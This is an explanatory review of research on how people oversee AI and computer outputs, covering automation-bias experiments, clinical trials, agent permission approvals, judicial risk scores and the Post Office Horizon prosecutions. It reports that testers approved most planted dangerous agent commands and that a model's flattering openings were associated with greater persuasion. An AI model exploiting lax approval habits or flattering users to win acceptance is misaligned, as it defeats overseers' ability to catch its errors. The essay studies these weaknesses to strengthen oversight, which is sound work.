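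Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The researchers picked a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. To maximise expected earnings under this rule, a participant should bid 50 cents multiplied by her estimate of the chance of success. If the demonstrations were a fair guide, the bids should have been 45 cents after one error in ten, 35 cents after three and 25 cents after five.

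The actual averages were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Bids fell by six cents as errors increased, but the demonstrations implied a drop of 20 cents. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted that they could do it well, which would explain why bids were low in general. If they thought their instructions would cut the chance of success by two-fifths, 27 cents was the right bid after one error, but they should have bid 15 cents after five errors instead of 21. So even allowing for these doubts, they responded too little to the number of errors.

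The difficulty of the failed tasks made no significant difference to the average bid, which was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger gap, because a failure on an easy task is more surprising and should leave people less sure of what else might go wrong.

It is more useful for an overseer to doubt the tool only on tasks that share the fault. If she has seen it fail only on diagrams with three or four boxes, she should bid less for those and not much less for the complicated ones. Average bids cannot show whether participants did this, because low bids for simple diagrams and high bids for complex ones could cancel out. But the result is evidence against the idea that people have a strong natural aversion to uneven reliability, which might have kept them from trusting such systems too much.

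### When the system declines to answer

A system that gives no advice when it is likely to be wrong warns users without requiring them to look for errors themselves. Developers have therefore worked on deciding when a model should abstain. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how abstention affects people's response to the advice the system does give.

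In one experiment, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response, and could then change their choice. In one group the AI always gave advice. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its advice was likely to help, and on two of the middle questions the AI displayed "No advice available." On the last two questions both groups received advice of the same quality.

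Among the 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, those who had seen the AI abstain accepted its later advice 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those who had not. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68.1% with abstention and 73.4% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The effect of abstention differed significantly between the two groups. Wolczynski and colleagues' explanation is that abstention reduced the effort it took people who thought of themselves as experts to compare each recommendation with their own opinion.

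Another possible explanation is that the second group gave the AI's advice more weight because they had been told it would give advice only when it could help. That reason was false in this experiment, because the researchers had chosen at random which questions the AI stayed silent on, and its advice was always sound. On two of the middle questions, the always-advising AI had also recommended an alternative no better than the choice many participants had already made, which people with firm opinions may have found tiresome. The experiment tested the announcement, the silences and the missing recommendations together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

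Either way, people's trust changed even though the quality of the advice did not. If a company announces that its system gives advice only selectively, its most confident overseers could become more receptive, but this would be an improvement only if the system were more reliable on the cases it answers.

### Whether advice makes people less willing to say "I don't know"

An overseer can suspend judgement and hold the change back instead of accepting or rejecting a verdict. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this third option, with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the model,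 Step 3.5 Flash, almost always gave a wrong answer.

The table shows the share of questions on which people declined to answer. When money was at stake, they gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined.

| How people received AI answers | No stakes, without AI | No stakes, with AI | Stakes, without AI | Stakes, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
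| Live, on request | 36% | 6% | not tested | not tested |
| Recorded, on request | 44% | 3% | not tested | not tested |
| Recorded, on request, then a confidence rating | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Recorded, on request, with a reminder of any stakes at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Displayed without a request | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Access to AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers in every version. When nothing was at stake, people with AI were right on 9.2% of the questions and people without it on 27.5%. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

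Default trust would produce some of this behaviour in anyone. A participant who has never seen the cartoon has no reason of her own to reject "green", so she follows the policy correctly if she accepts it. The mistake is applying the policy to a source with no record on questions of this kind. But the fall in right answers shows that people also let the AI's answer replace their own memory of the film or a good guess they could have made. Once AI was available, they gave wrong answers to roughly two-thirds of the questions they would have answered correctly by themselves. Replacing their own judgement in this way resembles preemption, but without the evidence of superior reliability that Zagzebski requires.

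Financial stakes changed the results only moderately. With a reminder of the stakes at every question, people with AI asked for its answer on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and were right on 16% instead of 11%. They should have been much more cautious, because when a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, it makes sense to answer only if one is more likely right than wrong. Under these rules, people with AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions, while people without it lost about three cents because their right and wrong answers nearly balanced.

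Marcoccia and colleagues found that higher stakes increased people's rate of declining by similar amounts with and without AI, although they had predicted that AI would weaken the effect. They conclude that people can still recognise their ignorance when an AI answer is available, but are less willing to act on it. Their experiment does not show whether the same thing happens with a system that is usually right. If it does, the loss would be much smaller on average, but the overseer would be giving up the best response to an unfamiliar kind of change, which is to decline.

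### Rewards and feedback

Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested whether rewards and feedback help people reject a chatbot's wrong answers. Some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for participants who received neither rewards nor feedback. They also followed it slightly more often when it was right, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

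The improvement was smaller than it seems, because rewards and feedback also made people better at answering the questions on their own. On one question that everyone answered without the chatbot, accuracy was 64% with rewards and feedback and 42% without. Wrong advice from the chatbot lowered accuracy to 46% in the rewarded group, a loss of nearly 19 points, and to 31% in the other group, a loss of nearly 12. People who were trying harder therefore made fewer mistakes in total but had more correct answers to lose when the chatbot was wrong.

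The experiment combined rewards with feedback, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Other results suggest that feedback mattered more. Marcoccia and colleagues offered rewards without feedback and saw only small gains in accuracy, though their questions were also harder to reason about. Jones and colleagues gave feedback without rewarding right answers, and found that people responded to a model's record only when they received feedback. Overseers get this kind of feedback from audits, which someone has to spend time on.

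### Explanations and answers that people can check

Adding an explanation to a verdict can make people more likely to accept a wrong one. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, one-line hints and full conversations gave the same answers, but only the conversations offered arguments. On the final question, where the model was always wrong, 17% of participants gave up their right answer after a hint and 42% did so after a conversation.

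The model's arguments also helped people recognise right answers. In the first four exchanges, among participants who received no feedback, hints that contradicted the participant succeeded 25% of the time when the hint was right and 32% when it was wrong. In conversations, the figures were 81% and 48%. Arguments thus raised acceptance of right answers by 56 percentage points and of wrong answers by 16. At those rates, they would do more good than harm unless the model was wrong at least three and a half times as often as it was right when it disagreed with its user.

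How well people could use the arguments depended on how confident they were beforehand. Jones and colleagues combined their experiments to estimate how much more often a language model persuaded people when it was right than when it was wrong. The difference was about one percentage point for people who had been 50% confident in their first answer and about 17 points for those who had been 90% confident, mainly because people who were confident and right were harder to mislead. An explanation is therefore least useful as a test of the verdict when the overseer knows little about the question. In the newly adopted programming language, she should expect a good explanation and a bad one to affect her in much the same way.

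Some of what persuades people is unrelated to whether the advice is correct. The model's odds of persuading a participant were about two and a half times as high when its opening message flattered them, after the researchers adjusted for what the participant had written first. They did not assign flattery at random, so this is only an association. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the designs that best reduce automation bias encourage people to verify an answer independently. But simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

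The tasks in these experiments differ in how easily people could verify an answer. If the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20, so anyone who does the sum can reject the chatbot's answer. The aircraft task gave participants a guide to compare with the picture. The film questions gave them nothing to check against, and higher stakes improved accuracy least on those questions. This comparison is only suggestive, because the rewards and participants also differed between studies, but it is consistent with the idea that motivation helps people only when they have some way to find the error.

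A link to a source would let people verify an AI's answer to a factual question, provided they opened it and the passage supported the answer. In code review, specific claims that someone could disprove would serve the same purpose.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Requiring people to form their own opinion first should make them less likely to adopt an answer without thinking. The low rates for cadets fit this idea, but participants also answered first in the studies by Jones and colleagues and by Wolczynski and colleagues, and they often changed their minds. In the study by Jones and colleagues, they gave up as many as two-thirds of the answers they were 95% sure of. So answering first is weak protection against a persuasive argument from a source people have learned to trust.

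None of these experiments gave the same task to people who answered first and people who did not, so they cannot show how much answering first helps. Comparing results between studies cannot show this either, because the tasks and the advice differ too much.

Answering first also leaves a record of where the person and the machine disagreed. A second reviewer could start with those cases, which contained most of the system's mistakes in the earlier worked example. The record is useful even if the overseer later changes her mind, as long as the company keeps her original answer. It doesn't help with the hundreds of changes she never has time to judge herself.

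### From the laboratory to systems that are usually right

The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than most companies would tolerate. About half of its answers were wrong in the work of Shaw and Nave and of Kahn and colleagues, and nearly all were wrong in the film questions. Researchers use high error rates to get enough wrong answers to study. If an assistant were wrong 1% of the time, asking 1,000 people seven questions each would produce only about 70 wrong answers. But the high error rates also mean that we can't use the average harm in the experiments to estimate the average harm from a real system.

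In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a right answer from the chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 points and a wrong one lowered it by 14.3. If people responded the same way however accurate the chatbot was, access to it would raise their average accuracy whenever it was right more than 36% of the time. A chatbot that was right 95% of the time would raise their accuracy from 46% to about 69%. Participants who look gullible when half of the answers are wrong would then be following a sensible policy, and would do better still if they consulted the chatbot every time.

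The chatbot has to be right more often to help people who do well without it. In the group with rewards and feedback, a right answer from the chatbot added about 17 points and a wrong one took away about 19, so it had to be right about 53% of the time to help on balance. These estimates are rough because they depend on a single unaided question per person.

But people probably react differently to better systems. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The 67% of participants who gave up a right answer after watching a model succeed four times are a small example of the same problem. An overseer who used the laboratory rates to estimate how many errors she would catch could therefore be too optimistic, even though relying on the system gave much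 better results on average than in the laboratory.

The participants also had little chance to learn what the AI tended to get wrong, since most made between five and ten decisions in a single session. A reviewer or clinician who uses one system for years may learn its typical errors, but may also become less attentive, and 15-minute experiments cannot show which tendency is stronger.

Participants also couldn't use many of the methods an overseer would normally use to look for defeaters. Jones and colleagues told people not to consult outside sources and excluded those who admitted doing so, and Shaw and Nave gave their online participants a similar instruction. An overseer who doubts a verdict can run the program, send the question to a different model or ask a colleague who knows the language. The experiments measure how well people judge an answer by thinking about it, which is harder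 than judging one they can test.

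## Professionals and deployed systems

Professional overseers know their subject, can check an answer with their usual tools and may see someone harmed if they get it wrong. But they also see so many correct verdicts that accepting them can become a habit. Trials with doctors, records of how programmers use AI agents and a study of judges give some idea of whether that habit outweighs their expertise and the risk of harm.

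### Doctors who received deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a mid-2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had already taken a 20-hour course on language models and how to evaluate their output. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. Half saw the model's real recommendations, while the other half saw versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with the real recommendations and 73.3% with the altered ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

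These averages include three cases where both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did may have been nearer 40 points. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that every participant had taken the course. The trial therefore shows that training did not prevent the harm, but it can't show whether training reduced the harm. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none.

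In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in using AI diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that were again wrong in three. As a warning, half of the physicians also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average from three other language models of different families. The doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

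The traffic light gives doctors a defeater they did not have to find themselves, and the result suggests that they will use one if they get it. The trial tested both signals together, but the benchmark figure was the same for every case, so doctors could not have used it to identify the three to doubt. The benefit may be smaller with real mistakes, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and the three rating models were not especially likely to share them. If ChatGPT makes a mistake that other models also tend to make, the light may stay green.

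Seeing the model's reasoning may help less. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a biased answer often kept their original diagnosis or did worse, and showing them the model's chain of thought did not reduce the effect. They tended to rate the biased answers poorly, so some apparently noticed a problem but could not correct for it. The estimates are too imprecise to show how large the effect was.

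Experience offers some protection against wrong AI advice. In an experiment described by Sánchez, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 20% of the time and very experienced ones 46%, compared with about 80% for both groups when it was right. In a 2025 study of X-ray interpretation, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points among all participants and 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised it by about 13 points, both overall and among students.

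As in the laboratory experiments, errors were far more common in these trials than they would be with a well-tested system. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without an AI model. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, or 2.3%. Accuracy improved in more observations than it worsened. It fell after AI assistance in 32 observations, and the researchers classed 12 of these as strict cases of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, or one for every ten wrong predictions. But the pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 wrong predictions, since they might have been wrong about some of those cases without the AI.

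Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4, a model now long out of date. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. By Raz's track-record argument, they should have deferred to it much more. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when a doctor can easily check its output, for example by looking at a spot it has marked on an image. Checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. None of the trials in the review tested this explanation directly, but it fits the better results from breast screening.

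### Breast screening with one reader instead of two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI system gave each examination a score from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

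Default trust applied here only to the second reading. A low score removed that reading, but a radiologist still looked at every woman's images. Sánchez reports that the number of readings fell by 44%. The table combines figures from his review with the final results in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
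|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. They matter most for judging default trust because they include cancers that a falsely reassuring score helped radiologists miss. The trial did not establish that AI reduces them. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the results are compatible with a change between a 35% fall and an 18% rise. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rise of less than 20%. The researchers did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many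 of the additional cancers would never have caused harm.

The single remaining reader may also be a weaker check when she works with AI. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening radiologists read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. In MASAI, overall sensitivity rose with AI, so any such losses were smaller than the gains elsewhere.

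Improving the system may not remove the errors that people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of the AI on past mammograms from Norway. The older version, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found by screening and 45.0% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but left the second almost unchanged at 44.5%. Some interval cancers may not yet have been visible, so a low score was not necessarily a mistake. But a team that tested the update only on cancers its radiologists had found would have overestimated how much safer the update made it to remove a second reader.

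### Whether clinicians lose skill

Default trust depends on the overseer being able to recognise a defeater, which may become harder if she stops practising. The best direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can develop into bowel cancer. Sánchez reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The study compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after.

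The six-point fall has a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. It remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences, but the study was not randomised, so a change in working conditions or in the patients who came for unassisted procedures could explain part of it. Sánchez's search found no other study that measured loss of skill directly, and this one does not show whether the effect lasts or occurs in other specialties.

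Even if loss of skill caused the whole fall, AI could still improve detection overall. In a separate trial of 685 patients, AI assistance raised the detection rate by 14.4 points, from 40.4% to 54.8%. A clinic that gained that much with AI and lost six points without it would find more adenomas than before it adopted AI, as long as it used AI in at least 30% of procedures. This rough estimate combines results from different hospitals and assumes the gain would last even if doctors' own skills kept declining.

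The more serious harm is that an overseer's checks become less useful. If reviewing fewer changes lowers her skill, she catches a smaller share of errors, and under the cost rule she should then check even less. She could break this cycle by regularly reviewing some changes without seeing the AI's verdict, which would also let the company measure how well she does alone.

### Programmers who approve or interrupt AI agents

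Programmers who use AI agents decide many times a day whether to accept an action they haven't examined. Users of Anthropic's agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A user can often tell without reading any code that a plan isn't what she wanted, whereas judging a command may require technical knowledge and a pause in her work.

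Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in about 400,000 sessions. People made around 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers, working in an artificial environment, also had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects, so they may have been more careless. Still, the decline during sessions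 is what one would expect if approval becomes a habit.

The figures also show that a person reviewing commands after the classifier would catch few of the dangerous ones it missed. The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers rejected six of those, or about 5%. A person's approval also barely changes the probability that a command is dangerous. If 1% of commands are dangerous, and people approve 97% of safe commands and 86% of dangerous ones, an approved command still has a 0.9% chance of being dangerous.

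Experienced users give AI agents more autonomy but also interrupt them more often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rises to more than 40% by 750 sessions. New users interrupt the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does after one instruction), and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

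That strategy closely resembles default trust. The user accepts an action without evidence for that particular action, but watches for a reason to stop. Someone who approves request after request without reading them appears to check everything, but isn't looking for reasons to stop. The agent sometimes gives the user a reason to pause by asking for clarification, and on complex tasks it does this more often than people interrupt it. But it can't ask about a problem it hasn't detected.

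Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. In Anthropic's sample, users made 32% of interruptions to provide missing technical context or corrections, and 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. They made others because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the same proportions apply to experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

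This rate doesn't measure the errors that users miss. In 1,000 turns, experienced users would make about 29 such interruptions. If all 29 were responses to errors, users would have caught about 90% of the errors if the agent had made 32, but only 10% if it had made 290. Anthropic's interruption figures would be the same in both cases. The comparison between new and experienced users is also uncertain, because people who had bad results may have stopped using the product long before their 750th session.

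Some evidence suggests that people who delegate more have good reason to. In Anthropic's study of expertise, one instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Novices reached a verified success in 15% of sessions, while those with at least intermediate expertise did so in 28% to 33%. But a verified success required only that the session appeared to achieve its goal and left evidence such as passing tests or saved code, so a billing change that passed its tests but leaked invoices could count. Claude also rated both expertise and success from the transcripts, so anything it tends to miss would affect the results.

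Planted faults or random audits would show how many errors experienced users miss. A company should also separate actions that can be undone from those that can't, because interrupting after the damage is done does not help. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API appear irreversible. If users had to approve only those, they would have few enough requests to read each one properly.

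### How a pattern in judges' overrides became visible

People who see one case at a time cannot detect some failures. Hundreds of American hospitals were using a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez cites a later study of 38,455 hospital stays in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor could see that a particular alert was wrong but could not work out these rates from her own patients.

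In the early 2000s, courts in Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. A score below a cutoff came with a recommendation to replace prison or jail with an alternative punishment. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff. Those who narrowly received the recommendation were six percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation influenced judges, but they followed it in fewer than half of the cases where it was given.

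Judges were especially lenient with young defendants, who tend to have high risk scores. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that using the score raised young people's chance of incarceration by four percentage points relative to older defendants, and that full compliance would have raised it by 15. The leniency doesn't show that judges were bad at predicting crime, because courts traditionally consider young people less blameworthy. A judge might accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves a shorter sentence. An override can count as an error only if the person's decision and the machine's output are meant to answer the same question.

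Judges also gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score, which is harder to defend. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) takes this figure from the 2024 version of the study. This gap would turn a 12-month sentence into one of about 13 to 15 months, and a judge could plausibly justify either in an individual case. The guidelines also did not require judges to give a written reason for choosing between the recommended alternative and an ordinary sentence within the normal range. The pattern appeared only when researchers compared sentences across the state.

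The 2019 version of the study found no statewide evidence that the risk score made racial disparities worse, though the gap did grow in the courts where the score seemed to have the most influence. In the abstract of the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, incarceration would have fallen but young people's sentences would have been longer. The lesson for software oversight is that the company should audit the verdicts an overseer overrides as well as the ones she accepts. If she rejects "safe" verdicts more often for changes by junior developers, for example, the pattern might look unreasonable even when each rejection looks reasonable.

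### Stating what would have changed the decision

Lumbroso proposes that every consequential choice, whether an AI system's recommendation or a person's decision about it, should be recorded with a condition that would have changed it, in a form that someone else can test. He defines a rubber stamp as an approval that would have been "yes" whatever the content. His format for recording decisions therefore includes the options, a recommendation, the reasons, a level of confidence and a "falsifier", meaning something that would cause the author to revise the recommendation. In one example, the recommended login method for a mobile app does not check on every request whether a user still has access. Under the falsifier, the choice would reverse if a security review required the app to cut off access at the next request.

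A good condition helps the overseer decide where to look for a defeater. The system might report that the billing change is safe because the invoice page checks the customer's identity, and that it would have returned "unsafe" if another page could fetch invoices without that check. She can search for such a page, and if she finds one, she has a rebutting defeater. The system could instead write that it would have returned "unsafe" if the code had contained a security flaw, but that is true of any change, so she would have nothing specific to search for.

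Bad conditions may be common. When Lumbroso audited ten falsifiers from his own team's work, all ten described what a mistake would cost, such as a week of extra work, instead of what would reverse the decision. Even a specific condition might have nothing to do with how the model chose. He therefore proposes a test in two parts:

1. A second reader sees only the record and predicts whether the choice would change if a particular fact about the task were different.
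2. The same model receives the original task and the altered one, without the record, and an examiner compares its choices with the prediction.

For the billing change, removing the identity check should change the verdict to "unsafe", but renaming a variable should not change it. If the verdict stays "safe" without the check, the stated reason does not seem to affect the answer, which gives the overseer an undercutting defeater. She would need to repeat the test before relying on the result, since a model's answers can vary between runs.

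Lumbroso has not yet run the test, and a false verdict could pass it. Suppose the system treats any page with an identity check as safe, even if the check compares the wrong account number and the page leaks invoices. Removing the check would change the verdict, as the record predicted, so the false verdict would pass. Lumbroso accepts that the test shows whether a record predicts the model's choice, not whether the record's premises are true. A condition also can't cover a problem that the system overlooked, and omissions were a large part of the errors in the security explanations that *Trusting the Tool* examined.

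Lumbroso's examples are stronger support for asking for checkable claims than for asking for falsifiers in particular. In a public software project he maintains, a draft decision recommended turning an option off by default. A collaborator looked at the code and found that the option had been off since 2022, so Lumbroso withdrew the recommendation. The collaborator caught the mistake by checking an ordinary factual premise, not a falsifier. Lumbroso also cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources they could check and inconsistencies they could notice helped them tell the two apart. That result makes it plausible that a specific falsifier would help, but the study did not test falsifiers.

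The proposal would work differently for judges, because a judge can't decide the same case again without remembering it. Suppose a Virginia judge wrote that she would have chosen the alternative punishment if the defendant had been employed. An auditor could check whether she chose it for other defendants who had jobs, and whether she did so equally often for Black and white defendants. Her statement would make the comparison more precise, though the auditor would still need many cases. Lumbroso does not claim that written reasons would have reduced the disparity in Virginia, and he warns that people can invent reasons for a decision they have already made.

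An overseer who receives 1,000 verdicts a day has no time to read a falsifier for each, and she could easily start approving them by habit. Falsifiers would be most useful where a program can check them. If a verdict depends on the condition that no page fetches invoices without an identity check, the company could test for this automatically, now and after every change, and alert her only when the test fails. Where a condition is too vague to test, she should give the verdict no more weight than a bare "safe".

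## How courts and legislators have set the default for machine evidence

When one side in a trial disputes a machine's output, the court needs a rule about who has to prove what, which is a separate matter from what anyone should believe. In England and Wales from 1986 to 2000, a party in a criminal case had to show that a computer had been working properly before using its output as evidence. Since then, courts there have presumed that the computer was working properly unless someone gives them a reason to doubt it.

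### Section 69 and its repeal

English courts had long presumed that mechanical instruments were in working order if nothing suggested otherwise. A witness could report what a speedometer or a traffic light had shown without an engineer having to testify that it worked. In *Castle v Cross* (1984), the High Court applied the same presumption to a breath-testing machine.

Parliament took the opposite approach to computers in section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reproduces the main part of the text. The section made a statement in a computer-produced document inadmissible unless the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. That party also had to show that the computer had been operating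 properly at the time, or that any fault could not have affected the document's accuracy.

This required positive evidence, but courts made the requirement easy to meet. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills and central computer had given no trouble. She had to be familiar with the system but not a computer expert. Her evidence was a good reason to think that the tills had not broken down, but a much weaker reason to think that they had made no rare error in a single transaction.

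In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. It argued that the section missed the main causes of inaccuracy, because most computer errors were either obvious at once or came from people entering wrong data. It also argued that computers were becoming too complex for anyone to certify, especially when a party had received a document from somebody else's system. Finally, it argued that the rule was inconsistent, because the rule covered a printout submitted as evidence but not the same printout when an expert relied on it to form an opinion.

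Parliament repealed section 69 without replacing it, and in 2000 the courts returned to a rebuttable presumption that computers work correctly, which contrary evidence can overturn. If a party shows that the software *may* not have been working correctly, whoever relies on the evidence must prove that it was. Courts therefore trust the machine by default until someone gives a reason to doubt its reliability, and on that wording the reason need not be strong. But the UK government's press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* describes the presumption as holding unless there is "explicit evidence to the contrary", which sounds much harder to produce.

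The Commission's point about obvious errors was also weaker than it looked. Even if most errors are obvious, people will correct most of the obvious ones long before a trial, so the errors that reach court will mainly be ones nobody could see.

### The Horizon prosecutions

From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who were self-employed and managed most branches, entered each sale and payment, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. When a branch had less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster. It also prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters for offences such as theft and false accounting.

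In law, the prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But the evidence that any money was missing was often Horizon's own figure, and the court presumed Horizon was working. A sub-postmaster could say she had taken nothing and could not explain the shortfall, but to show that the system might have failed, she needed records of how it had failed before. Fujitsu held those records, including a log of known errors, engineers' notes on problems that branches had reported, and detailed transaction data. She had to request them through the Post Office, which was prosecuting her and maintaining that Horizon was sound.

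At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, the prosecution accused her of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey. Her computer expert suggested ways Horizon might have produced the shortfall but could not identify a fault at her branch. The defence complained repeatedly that it had not received the records it needed. Weeks before the trial, a Fujitsu engineer had described in writing a fault that hid discrepancies at some branches, but the defence never saw the document. The jury convicted her, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

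The document would have given the jury a reason to doubt the assurances they heard about Horizon, and the defence a reason to ask what similar faults there were in the version that produced the figures in her case. It would not have shown that those figures were false, because the fault was in a newer version.

In 2019 the High Court examined Horizon in *Bates v Post Office*, a civil claim by about 550 people, most of them former sub-postmasters. Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts many times. He called the version in use until about 2010 "not remotely robust" and found that its successor still had a significant number of bugs, though he considered the version in use from 2017 far better. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's data remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years. The known-error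 log, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing, was central evidence.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. It said the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a real loss and leaving the accused to show that no loss had occurred. Flinders reports in *UK government risks 'perpetuating' Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* that in 2024 the government introduced legislation to overturn about 900 convictions based on Horizon evidence.

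A system can cause this much harm even if it is rarely wrong. Suppose a network of 12,000 branches closes its accounts every month, or 144,000 accounts a year. If software creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000, there will be about 14 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes real shortfalls equally often, half of the shortfalls will be false, although the system is right about 99.99% of accounts. A presumption that computers usually work is based on the 99.99%, but the court sees only the accounts with shortfalls.

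### Whether the presumption was to blame

In its press release, the UK government blames the wrongful convictions on "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence". It adds that no change to the presumption could protect a defendant against a party that misleads the court. But it accepts that a change could help defendants question computer evidence and put more pressure on the party supplying it to make sure it is reliable.

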